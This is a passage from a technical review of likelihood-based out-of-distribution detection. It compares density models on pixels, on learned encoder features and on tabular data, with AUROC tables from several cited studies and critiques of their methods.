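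Tables that collect results from several papers can also mix different quantities. Serrà and colleagues list 0.420 in a table of AUROCs for the typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues on SVHN. That number is the share of two-image SVHN batches the test flagged at a false alarm rate of about 1%. Read as an AUROC, it would be worse than guessing, but a detector with those two rates has an AUROC of at least 0.70 if its ROC curve has the usual concave shape.

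Many methods also use some knowledge of the outliers. Ren and colleagues tuned their CIFAR-10 background model on greyscale copies of CIFAR-10, which earlier work had shown to score too high, as SVHN does. Kim and Yoon use one value of α for all pairs with each flow, but they examined its effect on the same pairs they report. SPEM also depends on the choice of feature network. For FashionMNIST and MNIST, its AUROC is 0.96 with ResNet-50, 0.86 with ResNet-101 and 0.92 with ResNet-152.

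The largest gap in these comparisons is in testing datasets with similar image statistics. Ren and colleagues tested only two image pairs, both with much simpler OOD images. Kim and Yoon tested five pairs, each in both directions, but did not test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Serrà and colleagues tested that pair with PixelCNN++ and FLIF and got an AUROC of 0.535 for CIFAR-100, hardly different from the 0.514 for new CIFAR-10 images.

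## Densities over learned features and tables instead of pixels

If pixels cause the inversion, computing the same likelihood on data other than pixels should remove it. For images, the usual alternative is to train the density model on features from an encoder, which can be a classifier or a representation network such as DINOv2. These features are typically a few hundred or a few thousand numbers per image.

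### Early tests on learned features

Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, worked with a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator turns a code z of 100 random Gaussian numbers into a picture. They calculated a log-likelihood for each generated picture x from

log p(x) = log p(z) − ½ log det(JᵀJ)

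where J is the Jacobian of the generator. They then trained another network to predict this number from the picture alone, so that they could score real images. With a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST digits scored far above CIFAR-10 photographs. With a GAN trained on every digit except 1, the 1s still scored highest.

The CIFAR-10 result reversed when the second network learned to predict only log p(z), the density of the code. CIFAR-10 photographs now scored above digits, and the 1,024 highest-scoring images were all photographs. Krusinga and colleagues explain that distances between codes reflect image content better than distances between pixels do.

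The evidence is limited to histograms and example images. The CIFAR-10 GAN presumably has no code that produces a digit, so a digit's score depends on how the second network extrapolates. That network also had little variation to learn from, because the log-density of a random 100-number code has a standard deviation of only 7 nats.

In a more direct test, Kirichenko and colleagues used EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, to turn each image into 1,792 features, then trained RealNVP on those features. The table compares the resulting AUROCs with those of RealNVP trained on pixels.

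| Training data | OOD data | Pixels | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |

Detection improves for every pair, including the easy one, for which several corrected scores made detection worse. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the number of features is more than half the number of colour values, so the lower dimension can't fully explain the improvement. But they also replaced the convolutional networks inside the flow with fully connected ones, and in Schirrmeister and colleagues' experiment that change improved detection of MNIST even on pixels.

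### Diffusion densities on classifier features

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a diffusion model on the 512 features of ResNet-18, a classifier trained with labels to recognize the classes of the training images. They derive two scores from the probability-flow equation. The exact likelihood is the usual sum of the endpoint's log-density under a Gaussian and the accumulated change in volume. The prior likelihood is only the first of these terms, which corresponds to a flow's latent term. They expect the prior likelihood to work because the diffusion model's estimates are unreliable for unfamiliar features, which should then end up where the Gaussian density is lower.

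The table compares both scores with simpler density estimates on the same features. Each cell gives the average AUROC first for OOD datasets that resemble the training data, then for datasets that differ more. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, exact likelihood | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.52 / 0.64 |
| Diffusion, prior likelihood | 0.89 / 0.93 | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.59 / 0.71 |
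| Single Gaussian | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.64 / 0.75 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.51 / 0.51 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.93 |

With CIFAR-10 as training data, the exact likelihood detects SVHN with an AUROC of 0.93 and CIFAR-100 with 0.86. Serrà and colleagues' pixel models scored 0.08 on SVHN and at most 0.58 on CIFAR-100.

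On ImageNet-200, however, a single Gaussian beats both diffusion scores. It treats the features as independent, so its score depends only on how many standard deviations each feature lies from its average. Fitting it takes less than a minute, while the diffusion model took almost 19 hours to train. Järve and colleagues suspect that the diffusion network was too small or poorly tuned for 200 classes. That is plausible, but they don't test it by reporting how well each model fits the features of new images from the training source.

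The nearest-neighbour distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the closest training features, scores 0.82 and 0.93 on ImageNet-200. The features therefore contained the information needed for detection, but the diffusion density didn't use it. Leaving out the volume term improves the diffusion score by about 0.07 in both columns, so that term causes part of the problem.

Järve and colleagues also prove that the density of the training data, p(x), is the best possible score for detecting OOD data if the OOD data are spread uniformly. The best test ranks inputs by q(x)/p(x), where q is the density of the OOD data, and if q is constant, this is the same as ranking them by 1/p(x). In pixel space, uniformly distributed images look like static, which likelihood already detects perfectly. The theorem can explain success on features only if unfamiliar photographs are spread fairly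 evenly in feature space. Nobody has shown that they are, and whether a distribution is uniform depends on the coordinates, just as density does.

### Results at the scale of ImageNet

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* that likelihood fails because of the properties of image space, not because it is inherently flawed. Their diffusion model of CIFAR-10 pixels gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10, while one trained on ResNet-18 features gave CIFAR-10 the higher likelihoods.

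They then used all 1,000 ImageNet classes as training data. On the features of a vision transformer trained with labels, the diffusion likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.952 over four OOD datasets. The best other method that used no labels during detection reached 0.929. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (Cook, Lavoie and Waslander, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.982 for detecting textures with a flow trained in a single pass through ImageNet features. A feature density can therefore work well with varied training data, despite the ImageNet-200 result.

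### How much the encoder contributes

The main objection to this evidence is that the encoder may have separated images by content before the density model receives them. EfficientNet and the vision transformer learned from labelled photographs, and other encoders learned from far larger collections than the training set. In Kim and Yoon's SPEM, ResNet-152 features alone detected unfamiliar images about as well as the full method, which shows that a combined result can be misleading.

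Changing the encoder while keeping the same type of density model helps separate their effects. Ding and colleagues did this with three transformers that learned without labels and output 768 features each. MAE learned to predict the pixels in hidden patches of an image. DINO and its successor, DINOv2, learned by matching crops. The table shows AUROCs with ImageNet as training data. iNaturalist contains photographs of plant and animal species.

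| Encoder | Images it learned from | Density, average of four datasets | Nearest neighbours, average | Density, iNaturalist | Nearest neighbours, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ImageNet | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.414 | 0.480 |
| DINO | ImageNet | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.867 | 0.883 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

The difference of 0.23 between MAE and DINO most likely comes from their different training objectives, since both encoders learned from the same unlabelled ImageNet images. MAE learned to reproduce pixels, and the density of its features still ranks iNaturalist above ImageNet more often than not, so moving from pixels to features is not enough to prevent the inversion. DINO's result answers part of the objection by showing that an encoder can provide useful features after seeing only the in-distribution images, without their labels.

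The encoder also has to suit the type of image. Ding and colleagues trained densities on features of healthy tissue and tested whether they could detect tumours. The AUROC was 0.61 with DINO's features and 0.81 with features from a smaller transformer trained on tissue images. A larger transformer trained on tissue images reached 0.89. On each encoder's features, the AUROCs of the diffusion density and the nearest-neighbour distance differed by at most 0.04.

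### What the density adds to the same features

The nearest-neighbour distance is a useful comparison because it gives a crude estimate of density without a trained density model. Features are dense where neighbours are close. If it works as well as a diffusion model on the same features, the diffusion model's more detailed description of the distribution adds little.

In *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bhuyan (2026) compared the diffusion density with the distance to the 50 nearest neighbours on three encoders, using CIFAR-10 as training data. CLIP was trained on pictures paired with text, and ResNet-50 is a convolutional classifier. CIFAR-10-C contains damaged copies of CIFAR-10 images. Each cell gives the AUROC of the density, then that of the distance.

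| OOD dataset | CLIP | DINOv2 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.977 / 0.930 | 0.868 / 0.978 | 0.762 / 0.970 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.841 / 0.911 | 0.964 / 0.976 | 0.770 / 0.775 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.907 / 0.921 | 0.569 / 0.867 | 0.981 / 0.936 |

The nearest-neighbour distance is better in seven of the nine comparisons. When Ding and colleagues used five other classifiers as encoders, the distance beat the diffusion density every time, by 0.006 to 0.065.

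CIFAR-100 is again the best test of content. A density model over DINOv2 features detects it with an AUROC of 0.96, far above what plain pixel likelihoods achieve. Nearest neighbours do slightly better on the same features, so the improvement comes mainly from the encoder.

The densities still respond to image quality, and how strongly depends on the encoder. Bhuyan blurred CIFAR-10 images and added noise, which lowered the average log-likelihood by 4,171 on standardized ResNet-50 features but by only 81 on DINOv2's. Bhuyan attributes DINOv2's weak detection of damaged images to features that hardly change when an image is damaged. But the nearest-neighbour result of 0.867 shows that they change enough to be useful, so the density model is also responsible. Whether a detector should flag a damaged picture of a familiar object depends on its purpose.

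No single encoder worked best for every kind of change. Bhuyan therefore converted the likelihoods from all three encoders to p-values and used the smallest, which gave AUROCs of at least 0.94 on all three datasets. But with CIFAR-100 as the training data, the combined score detected SVHN with an AUROC of only 0.81.

Ding and colleagues provide the best evidence that the quality of the density matters too. They trained diffusion models on DINOv2 features, varying the number of layers, learning rate and training time, and the models with better bits per dimension detected OOD images better. The encoder was the same throughout, so it can't explain the difference. The relationship may not hold for other encoders, and Zhang and colleagues found a case on pixels where the model with the worse fit was better at detecting OOD images.

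By the entropy argument, even a perfect density model of the training source P assigns a higher average log-likelihood to an unfamiliar source Q than to P when P's entropy exceeds Q's by more than KL(Q‖P). Passing both sources through the same encoder cannot increase this divergence. So if a perfect density ranks Q above P on pixels but below P on features, the encoder must have reduced the entropy gap, for instance by discarding texture that varies more in P than in Q.

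### Tables of measurements

Tabular data allow a test without an encoder. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) used all 47 tables in ADBench, a benchmark in which each row is a list of measurements and some rows are anomalies. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns. The researchers trained the flow NICE on half the normal rows and tested it on the other half plus all the anomalies.

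The flow had an average AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the best of the 13 other detectors. It scored below 0.5 on only one table, *yeast* (0.465). Kim and colleagues chose each detector's settings to maximize its average on these same tables, so all the averages are probably somewhat too high.

A low AUROC can also mean that a table is hard for every detector. Kim and colleagues therefore count an inversion only if

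share of other detectors that beat the flow > β

smallest lead among those detectors > γ

No table met both conditions at any of the values tried, which ranged from 8/13 to 12/13 for β and from 0.3 to 0.6 for γ. On *yeast*, seven detectors beat the flow, one of them by only 0.0002. The rule is lenient, because one narrow win is enough to rule out an inversion however large the other leads are. But using the largest lead instead doesn't change the result, since no detector beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any table.

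Kim and colleagues give two reasons why the inversion is so rare in tables, one of which is that tables have few columns. If the columns are independent and each gives anomalies a slightly higher log-likelihood on average, the total average difference grows in proportion to the number of columns, while the random variation between rows grows only with its square root. To test this, they reduced images to a smaller number of nearly independent components and trained RealNVP on them. When they trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC for SVHN rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30.

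An AUROC of 0.349 is still an inversion, so fewer dimensions weaken the effect without removing it. In the Gaussian example from the entropy argument, the AUROC falls from 0.30 in one dimension to 0.02 in ten. However, having many columns doesn't guarantee an inversion. Many tables have more than ten, and the flow reached an AUROC of 0.875 on the widest one, *InternetAds*, which has 1,555.

The other proposed reason is that columns in a table are less strongly related than neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues measure this by estimating the number of directions in which the data really vary and dividing it by the number of columns. The ratio is 0.004 for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.39 to 0.81 for four example tables. Of the 28 tables where the flow ranked third or lower, 82% had a ratio below 0.5, but this is hard to interpret without the same figure for the other 19. The explanation doesn't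 fit learned features well, because the flow also detected anomalies well in a set of CIFAR-10 features whose ratio is 23/512, or 0.045, which is closer to that of images than to those of the four tables.

The choice of anomalies may also matter. With images, the inversion appears when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data, but anomalies in a table are often more scattered than normal rows. Kirichenko and colleagues avoided this bias on two particle-physics tables, with 15 and 50 columns, by training on each of the two classes in turn. The AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, with no inversion in either direction. Kim and colleagues left out raw genomic data, where tens of thousands of columns can be strongly correlated and both of their explanations would predict problems.
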